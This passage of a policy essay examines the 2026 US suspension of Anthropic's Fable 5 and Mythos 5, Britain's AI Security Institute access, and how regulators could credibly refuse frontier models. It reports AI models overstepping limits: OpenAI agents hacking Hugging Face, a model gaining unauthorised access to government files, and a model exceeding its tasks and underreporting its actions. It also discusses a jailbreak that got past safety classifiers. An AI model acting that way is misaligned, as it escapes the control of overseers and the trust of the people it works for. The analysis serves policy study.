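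Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged the government to lift the restrictions. Supporters of the order outside the administration included Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat. According to the law firm Steptoe, he agreed with the government and found the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

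Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous. It doesn't fully resolve the officials' worry, because a technique that gets past the safeguards on an easy task might also work on a hard one. Checking this would require trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It explains that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user can get past some blocks without reaching anything dangerous. This is plausible, but Anthropic describes no test of the technique on harder tasks, and officials had given the company only verbal evidence when they ordered the suspension.

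### Four reasons for one order

In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason from the jailbreak. He wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he cited a rule about specific countries but restricted access for all foreign nationals, and that he didn't explain what military use the models would enable.

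Officials had also worried about Chinese access to an earlier version of Mythos. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use the model. A source close to Anthropic said the customer was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic cut off its access without needing to be threatened. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks.

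| Concern | Reason to suspend Fable 5? | Reason to suspend Mythos 5? | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's jailbreak | Yes, if it was serious | Hardly, since only selected partners had access | Better safeguards |
| Foreign military intelligence | Only for users linked to certain countries | Only for users linked to certain countries | Checks on users |
| A customer with ties to China | No | Yes, until Anthropic had vetted its customers | Stricter vetting |
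| Weak government systems | Yes, if a jailbreak could unlock Mythos-level hacking | Yes, if partners might misuse or leak access | Repairs by the government |

Officials can reasonably have several concerns, and they were working quickly. But Anthropic could not tell from the letter what it had to change. By contrast, when the French regulator refused to let EDF start the Flamanville reactor, EDF knew it had to repair eight particular welds.

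### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list had about 100 organisations, including federal agencies, according to Quartz (2026). He also restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote in his letter that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

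Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June. He announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", and Anthropic restored public access the next day.

The model returned with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's measurements, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. So if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the classifier does little to reduce the danger from these requests. It matters much more if officials were right that the technique might have unlocked something worse.

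Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them, with its own staff to help with the tests.
- It would quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
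- It would work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

The early access and the reports should help officials judge the next model. The offer of staff and computing power is also useful, but it has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to release. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls. It could have been the classifier, the commitments, or progress on the government's own systems. A developer trying to learn from the episode wouldn't know whether to improve its safeguards or offer the government more help.

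### Whether this was a credible refusal

The government was clearly willing to act against Anthropic. Officials imposed the controls about a day after Jassy's call, even though Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. Fortune (2026) called the controls an existential threat to the company.

The suspension showed that the US government could use its export-control power against a frontier AI developer, though perhaps not lawfully. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence to export something. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. According to an expert cited by Reuters, the department had never before used its authority to impose controls on emerging technologies in this way.

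The main legal problem is that someone who uses Fable 5 receives its answers while the model stays on a server. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this doesn't amount to releasing the technology. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology isn't a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

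The Commerce Department could answer that rivals can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk (distillation). Rozenshtein adds that the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include some of a model's answers on hacking. He finds the legal framework at least plausible but doubts it would justify a ban on all foreign use.

Legion, a start-up that uses Anthropic's models, sued the government on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which left the courts little time to rule. Anthropic had complied immediately, so the government never had to show that it could enforce the order against a developer that resisted.

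Knowledge was the weakest condition. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a congressional committee in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that this was the job of CAISI, the department's testing centre. He also said that other departments hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

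Kessler's account could be accurate. The government had helped test Fable 5 before its release, so CAISI may already have known a good deal about its weaknesses. But Anthropic later reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view. Anthropic wants CAISI's approval, and it gave no test results. If the summary is right, the government's testers thought highly of the safeguards that officials considered too weak. Strong safeguards can still have one dangerous gap, but the officials would then have needed to explain what it was.

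No court or legislature overturned the suspension order. Lutnick allowed limited use while it was in force and lifted it himself after Anthropic changed its product. Most nuclear and offshore refusals end in a similar way, with the regulator accepting a revised case, so the return of Fable 5 doesn't show that the government gave in.

The episode differed from those refusals because nobody had asked Anthropic for a safety case. The company had test results and an argument that several imperfect safeguards together made misuse difficult, but it did not have to convince any official before the release, and no official had said what would be convincing. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the government, but did not publicly define that level.

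Anthropic objected to the process, not to the idea of a government veto. Two days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks. In its statement on the order, Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for a recall, no frontier developer could release a new model. In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) likewise considers perfect resistance to jailbreaks unattainable.

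Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since started to draft a way of scoring jailbreaks. The score would depend on how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low for the abilities it added. A regulator could adopt these criteria, but it would have to decide for itself what score requires taking a model off the market.

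### A state that can say no, an executive acting at its discretion, or a grudge

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 disproved the claim that no government would dare to take a national champion's popular product off the market. Officials wanted the model withdrawn, and it was gone by that night. The episode did not show that the government could reject a well-prepared safety case, explain its reasons and defend them if the company went to court.

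On another reading, the suspension shows only what the executive can do at its discretion. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't take part in the administration's voluntary testing scheme. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". Fear of a regulator makes developers repair their safety cases only if they expect it to punish weak ones. If they think it punishes companies it dislikes, they may put more effort into staying in favour.

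The third is that officials suspended Fable 5 because they were already angry with Anthropic. Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. One official told Axios that "everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor", and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might resolve the matter. Lin also found that the administration had punished Anthropic for its views months earlier, although she wasn't ruling on the Commerce Department's order.

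Substantial evidence also counts against a link between the suspension and the Pentagon dispute. A White House official said the two were unrelated, and the White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic before June. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. The Commerce Department also lifted its controls while the Pentagon was still defending its own measures in court.

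The treatment of OpenAI helps to separate these explanations. Officials left GPT-5.5 on the market even though, by Anthropic's tests, it could do everything shown in Amazon's report. That looks like favouritism if officials were worried about the vulnerabilities in the report, but more reasonable if they were worried about the stronger abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. An official's statement to Axios that no other model had passed the level of Mythos supports the second reading. The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) attributes this request to the model's advanced capabilities. A government that only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have had no reason to make it.

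Officials still treated OpenAI more gently, making a request before its launch, whereas they gave Anthropic a 90-minute deadline after its model was released. But OpenAI agreed to the request, while Anthropic had declined to withdraw a model that was already public, so the difference needn't be due to hostility. A fairer comparison would be with a similar jailbreak in an equally capable public model from OpenAI or Google. If officials let that company keep selling the model while it worked on a fix, there would be much stronger evidence that they held a grudge against Anthropic.

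On the present evidence, executive discretion is the best explanation. The restrictions on OpenAI make it unlikely that the quarrel alone caused the order, though it may well have made officials quicker to assume that Anthropic wasn't taking them seriously. Internal documents could change this assessment. Lin could judge the Pentagon's motives because the government had to hand over its records, which showed that officials kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after calling it a security risk. For the June order, the most useful document would be a CAISI analysis of the jailbreak dated before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. If CAISI had tested the technique by then and found that it unlocked dangerous abilities, the government had grounds for a refusal but didn't publish them. If the analysis came later, officials acted first and looked for evidence afterwards. Legion's lawsuit might have made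 such documents public, but now that the controls are gone, the court may have nothing left to decide.

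## What would a refusal cost a state that depends on the developer?

The US Commerce Department was acting against a domestic company when it suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and two weeks later it let federal agencies use the related Mythos 5 again. Most governments don't have that option. Britain relies on American developers for the models AISI tests and for some of its cyber defence. In September, Britain lost early access to a new model even though it hadn't refused anything.

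A refusal can also reduce a country's technical lead. The events of 2026 suggest that delaying one release by a few weeks has little effect on that lead, while stopping every domestic developer for months could reduce it a great deal. A regulator must also allow for the chance that a minister or legislature overrides it, because the country may then suffer from the delay and still face the risk.

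### How Britain lost access to Mythos 5.1

AISI receives models before release under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to The Indian Express. It therefore has no right to them. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with early access to both Mythos and Fable, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The government is usually less open about this. When an MP asked in January which developers had let AISI test their latest models, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government doesn't give "a running commentary" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). So outsiders often can't tell when AISI hasn't been given a model.

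On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, only to approved American organisations. The UK AI Security Institute hadn't tested it. Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes fears of a "protectionist" trend among American developers. Some people in Britain worried that only the US government would review future frontier models, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026).

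A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the British government played down its importance, according to Business Standard.

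On 12 October Narayan, by then the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the White House had dropped its request after he lobbied against it. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

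AISI has had early access to at least one Anthropic model since then. It tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before their release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

### Whether Anthropic or Washington decided

Anthropic chose who received Mythos 5.1, but probably not freely. In a letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so Anthropic hadn't singled out AISI. Anthropic had said at the launch that it was coordinating with the American government to give more organisations access, including foreign ones.

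The timing also suggests that Washington influenced Anthropic's decisions. Anthropic let AISI test its models in June, left it out in September, and let it test again in November, a month after the White House reportedly changed its mind. If Anthropic had lost interest in British testing, it would have had no obvious reason to resume then.

OpenAI's behaviour complicates this explanation. It released GPT-6 Astra in the same week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, but AISI tested Astra before its release. The American official had told Politico that US review came first for "every new frontier model". OpenAI could have followed that policy if American testers finished early enough for AISI to test the model before launch. Alternatively, officials may have been stricter with Anthropic after the June suspension, or Anthropic may have been more careful about annoying those officials. Anthropic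 gave AISI no explanation, according to Business Standard.

Neither company had a legal duty to comply with the White House's request, as far as is publicly known. But Anthropic's best models had recently been taken off the market with 90 minutes' notice, so it had every reason to doubt that a request was optional. A group of US advocacy organisations objected to the secrecy of these arrangements in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which criticised a "confidential process" that gives the federal government priority access to frontier models.

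A British regulator that rejected a model would therefore have to consider how the developer and the American government might respond. The developer could withhold its next model, but it would lose a useful tester. When Anthropic defended Fable 5 in June, it cited AISI's attempts to break the model's safeguards as evidence that the safeguards were strong. The American government would lose much less by cutting Britain off, since it has its own testers.

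AISI lost access to Mythos 5.1 in September without having rejected anyone's safety case, so leniency wouldn't have protected that access. This gives British officials a reason not to be lenient with developers, though the wish to keep their access may tempt them to be.

### What each government's testers can do

A government without enough experts of its own depends on the developer to explain the model under review. The American testing centre, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at around $80 million. Assuming each employee costs $250,000 a year, CAISI could afford 40 people and AISI 320 if neither spent anything on computing power.

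CAISSI has also had unstable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since then. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress started asking why. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one developer sees some benefit in a competent examiner.

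Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

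The case for this move is reasonable. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. CAISSI might also get more money and attention if it worked closely with decision-makers. During the Fable 5 suspension, outsiders couldn't tell how much the testers had contributed to the order. Officials who work with the testers are less likely to act before seeing the evidence.

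Critics worry, with some reason, that political staff will change or suppress findings to suit the industry. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that President Trump has given the White House's new AI task force the job of keeping America in the lead. Canada and Japan ran into trouble when one part of government had to both promote an industry and judge its safety. A finding that a model is dangerous would also carry less weight in court if the developer could show that White House staff had helped write it.

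Even a well-funded centre would struggle to review AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who has studied how to evaluate them, points out that there is still no standard way to test how safely they act. A tester who checks only that an agent booked a flight may miss a serious mistake it made on the way. A reviewer has to examine every step, which takes much more work. According to a fuller version of the Associated Press story carried by América TeVé, developers can also limit what outside evaluators see and do without their assessments.

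The United States has started to fill the gap with the developers' own resources. After the June suspension, Anthropic promised staff and computing power for government tests. If CAISSI comes to depend on that help, rejecting Anthropic's next model could leave it less able to assess the one after that.

Britain has more testers, but its government and AI developers still recruit from the same small group of people. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford doesn't run AISI, and ARIA doesn't review models, but ministers may get less frank advice about refusing a developer if their advisers hope to work for one.

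### When the government needs the same model

Governments also use frontier models to find weaknesses in their own computer systems. Anthropic worked with the American government to deploy Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Britain, officials found over 1,000 possible weaknesses in two trials of frontier AI, Narayan said in the speech reported by NDTV Profit. Jarvis, the security minister, has asked AI companies to join the government in a "generational endeavour" on cyber defence (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*).

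How much a government would lose without a particular model depends on how good the next best one is. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off found 81.3%, or about 150 fewer. Anthropic ran this test itself, and published flaws may be easier to find than new ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other frontier model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Both results suggest that a government would lose some capability without the best model but could cope for a while. Canada could not go long without the NRU reactor, because hospitals needed its isotopes within days.

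A regulator can also refuse public release while letting defenders use the model. Anthropic already does something similar by keeping Mythos for vetted organisations and selling the more restricted Fable to everyone else. Keeping a model from the public would also make it harder for criminals to use, so defenders would face fewer new attacks. Relying on a model for cyber defence therefore gives a government good reason not to ban it completely, but little reason to allow its general release.

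This works better for the United States than for its allies. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records an earlier plan to extend its defensive programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries, but Mythos 5.1 at first went only to American organisations. So British defenders could lose access to a model because of a decision in Washington, whatever their own regulator thought of the model.

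Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey call this danger a "foreign kill switch". They recommend that Britain run frontier AI on local systems and add the possible loss of access to its national risk register. They don't think Britain can compete directly with American and Chinese developers. The government is spending £1.6 billion on domestic AI, with £500 million for companies and £1.1 billion for hardware. Running a model locally would let Britain keep using it after a dispute, but Britain would still need a foreign developer's permission to get the next one.

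### The argument that rivals will go ahead anyway

The most serious objection to refusing a frontier model is that only the company under review has to stop. Its rivals keep working, and within a few months one of them releases something equally dangerous. The refusal has then only delayed the risk to the public, and the country that refused has lost its lead. If the rival is less careful or works for a hostile government, the refusal may have made the world more dangerous.

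Opponents of a slowdown in the United States often make part of this argument, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. They say restrictions could let China overtake America and that the risks are exaggerated. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks the companies should manage the risks themselves and that the warnings are "becoming a panic". But someone who thinks the danger is real can also accept the argument about competition with China, and may find it more worrying.

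How much a refusal would hurt the state depends largely on how far behind the rivals are. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, or about 15% of that gap. Even that overstates the setback, because Anthropic could keep developing its next model while the current one was off the market. Anthropic did lose revenue, and for two weeks its foreign employees couldn't use its best models.

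Epoch's four-month estimate gives a rough sense of how quickly capabilities spread, but it doesn't measure China's lag. Chinese companies make many of the leading open models, but companies elsewhere publish them too, and a Chinese laboratory may have a better model that it hasn't released. Two models with similar average scores can also differ greatly in a dangerous skill such as hacking. Estimating how long the United States could safely wait would require better evidence.

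A short lag also limits what a refusal can achieve. If a regulator keeps a model off the market and an equally capable open model appears four months later, anyone can download the open model and remove its safeguards. The delay may still be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. One American official gave roughly this reason for locking down Mythos in June. The delay would help much less against a danger that nobody can fix in four months, such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

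The argument that the country loses its lead is weaker when a regulator refuses only one of several domestic developers. While Fable 5 was unavailable, Americans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and some of Anthropic's lost sales presumably went to other American companies. The country would lose more if the regulator applied the same standard to all its leading developers and they all failed.

Releasing a model can also help foreign rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic, which has an interest in emphasising this threat, says that people illicitly distil Claude on an industrial scale and can reproduce its abilities without its safeguards. Rivals can't distil a model that stays off the market, so refusing its release might protect part of a country's lead. But according to Help Net Security, Anthropic found that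 its new protections cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. If these protections hold, distillation becomes a weaker reason to refuse a release.

An accident could reduce the lead more than a refusal would. Japan's regulators spared their utilities some short interruptions before 2011, but after the Fukushima accident nearly every reactor in the country shut down. The American government approved almost every offshore well until the Deepwater Horizon exploded, then halted work on 33 rigs. AI has already had a mild version of this, when OpenAI paused part of its training and held back its largest planned run after its agents hacked Hugging Face. In September the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. A much worse accident might lead governments to stop good models along with bad ones.

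The competitive argument is therefore strong against a long halt that applies to every developer in one country and none abroad, but weak against delaying a single model for a few weeks while its developer fixes a specific problem. When nuclear and offshore regulators sent submissions back, the result was usually closer to this shorter kind of delay, although some delays lasted years, and a frontier developer could hardly survive one that long.

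### What developers have given up voluntarily

Developers know better than outsiders how much a delay would hurt them, so their own decisions are useful evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic must have expected criticism for withdrawing a public pledge, so the change suggests that it thought pausing alone would hurt it badly.

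Seven months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. She described a trade-off in which a model that persists through obstacles is also more likely to exceed its instructions. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so OpenAI gave up an improvement its customers would have liked.

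This decision probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. The company could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, so customers missed only the improvement between the two versions. OpenAI could also try again at any time.

While training the model behind Fable 5.2, Anthropic also held back gains in some of the skills that could speed up AI research, such as designing better language models. It reports that the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related abilities, including coding, didn't suffer. This is a more direct sacrifice than a late release, because those skills could have helped Anthropic build its next model faster. Outsiders can't know how much it gave up without seeing the stronger version.

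In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry needed to "slow down" and let outsiders evaluate its models, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. This is compatible with Anthropic's decision in February, because a company may refuse to pause alone if it expects rivals to overtake it, yet be happy to pause if they have to pause too. A regulator that made them all pause could then give developers something they want but can't arrange by themselves.

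It is fair to be suspicious when leading companies endorse a slowdown, since they could benefit from one that keeps everyone in the same order, and a speech does not commit them to anything. But in 2026 both companies accepted delays of a few weeks without losing their place at the frontier, which is evidence against the claim that every delay is ruinous. There is much less evidence that they could accept a halt of many months while competitors continued.

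### When a refusal is worth its cost

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $500 billion, and refusing it would remove that chance. The refusal would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion. If the refusal cost the country $3 billion, the country would be $2 billion better off on average.

A company with annual sales of $60 billion would take in about $3 billion over 18 days. Its lost sales would overstate the country's loss, since many customers would use another model. But they leave out any lost cyber defence and any benefit to foreign rivals.

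Now suppose there is a 60% chance that someone overrides the refusal and releases the model anyway. The refusal prevents the loss only in the other 40% of cases, so its expected benefit falls to $2 billion. If the country still pays the full $3 billion, refusing leaves it $1 billion worse off on average, and a regulator who considered only these figures would accept the model.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of the disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, *q* the chance of an override and *C* the cost of refusing. A refusal is worthwhile if (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With the original figures, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of an override passes 40%. Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer:

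| Assumptions | Expected benefit | Expected cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of disaster, no override | $5 billion | $3 billion | +$2 billion |
| 60% chance of override | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| 60% chance of override, 2% chance of disaster | $4 billion | $3 billion | +$1 billion |
| No override, 0.5% chance of disaster | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | −$0.5 billion |
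| No override, but a rival's model brings back half the risk | $2.5 billion | $3 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| 60% chance of an override quick enough to cut the cost to $1 billion | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | +$0.2 billion |
| 60% chance of override, but a refusal that stands leads other developers to make repairs worth $3 billion | $3.2 billion | $3 billion | +$0.2 billion |

If a refusal is certain to stand, it is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is above 0.6%. If there is a 60% chance that it will be overridden, the threshold rises to 1.5%. The regulator would therefore have to distinguish a 0.6% risk from a 1.5% risk, and nobody can currently measure the risk from a frontier model that precisely.

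The cost of an overridden refusal is also uncertain. If a minister reverses the decision within days, customers barely notice and the country loses little. The damage could last longer if the developer responded by withholding its next model from government testers. Other developers would also learn that lobbying works, which would make another override more likely. The calculation leaves out this effect on later refusals because it treats each refusal as a single event.

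It also assumes that one country bears the whole loss and can prevent it by refusing. Britain could keep a model off its own market, but the model could still cause a disaster from a server in the United States. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that causes a $500 billion global loss, Britain would bear 4% of that loss, and refusing would halve Britain's risk. The expected benefit to Britain would be $100 million. Refusing would cost Britain less than it would cost America, because Britain has no leading developer to hold back. But losing early access to the next few models might easily cost Britain more than $100 million.

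Finally, the chance of an override depends on the other figures. A refusal with clear reasons is harder to reverse, and one that costs a powerful company a great deal will meet more resistance. The company knows what it is losing each day and can complain immediately, while the people who would have suffered in the disaster don't know who they are and, if the refusal works, never will. A government may therefore face heavy pressure to override a refusal even when the refusal would benefit the country as a whole.

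## What arrangements would make a refusal credible?

The fullest current plan for a regulator that could refuse a frontier model comes from a committee of British MPs. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November, lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a statutory right to examine models, the lack of safety evidence before release, and the lack of any power to halt deployment. According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks its developer can't control. The government normally has two months to respond, and it doesn't appear to have done so by early December.

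Twelve days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposed five principles for US legislation (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the whole industry. Under his plan, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

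Both plans would give a regulator legal power and better knowledge. They give less detail on what would make it willing to refuse, or what would stop a minister or president from reversing the decision.

### No release until acceptance

The simplest source of legal power is a law that bans the release of certain models until the regulator accepts the safety case. American drug law shows why the default matters. Before 1962 a company could sell a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within 60 days. In September 1960 Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still asking for data in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth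 defects. Thalidomide harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Congress then changed the law so that a drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it.

The old drug rule worked like the one for British offshore wells, and a more timid reviewer than Kelsey might have let thalidomide through. The British committee's plan could have the same weakness. A power to "delay or prohibit" deployment doesn't necessarily require a developer to wait for an answer, so the bill would need to state that requirement.

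David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, thinks a system like this would create a queue. In remarks quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls it a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driving licences. His worry is realistic. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator whose only team needed 30 days per model would have taken four months to review them.

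The committee would limit the problem by requiring a new assessment only after a material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use. The law could also set deadlines for reviews, as long as a missed deadline didn't count as acceptance. But the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and his colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its deadlines had more safety problems afterwards than drugs it approved at other times. The regulator should therefore be able to extend a review if it publishes its reasons.

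### A right to examine the model

A statutory right of access would improve the regulator's knowledge. The regulator could demand the exact version of the model that the developer plans to release, with its safeguards on and off, and enough time to test it. AISI needs the developer's consent for such access.

Britain can't seize a model from a server in California, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction. But if the regulator were denied access to a model, it could treat that as a lack of evidence and keep the model off the British market. Britain would have to do without the model if the US government told the developer not to share it. The threat would be more convincing if Britain asked for the same access that the EU can already demand, since the developer would have to prepare that access for the EU anyway.

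Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access, could learn things that a tester would miss. Anthropic promised in September to admit them, and OpenAI matched the pledge. Amodei now wants a law requiring them at every frontier company. They could be officials or members of government-licensed private organisations, and he cites bank supervision as a model, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

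Embedded evaluators can see what a company leaves out of its submission, which is their main advantage. An evaluator inside Chubu Electric, for example, might have noticed how staff picked the seismic waves they submitted for Hamaoka. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another for its own decisions. An embedded evaluator could check which one the staff follow.

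The companies have already fallen short of their pledges. According to thezvi, they have let evaluators in but not shown them everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property. Bank supervision is also a cautionary example. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its work. He found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks and that its staff were afraid to speak up.

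A hostile opinion piece in Hot Air objects that the available evaluators belong to a small AI safety movement with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece doesn't show that these ties have distorted any evaluation, but a rival whose model had been refused could easily use them to attack the decision. The regulator could pay the evaluators itself, exclude people with recent ties to a developer, and rotate evaluators between companies every year or two. It would also need to hear from the evaluators directly, and they would have little more power than consultants if a company could dismiss them.

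### A separate regulator with its own income

The committee divides the work between three bodies. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This should make the regulator more willing to refuse, because its officials wouldn't have to promote the industry or stay on good terms with developers for the sake of research. Linda Keen's dismissal over the NRU reactor showed that separation isn't enough by itself, and the French government never tested ASN's independence over Flamanville 3.

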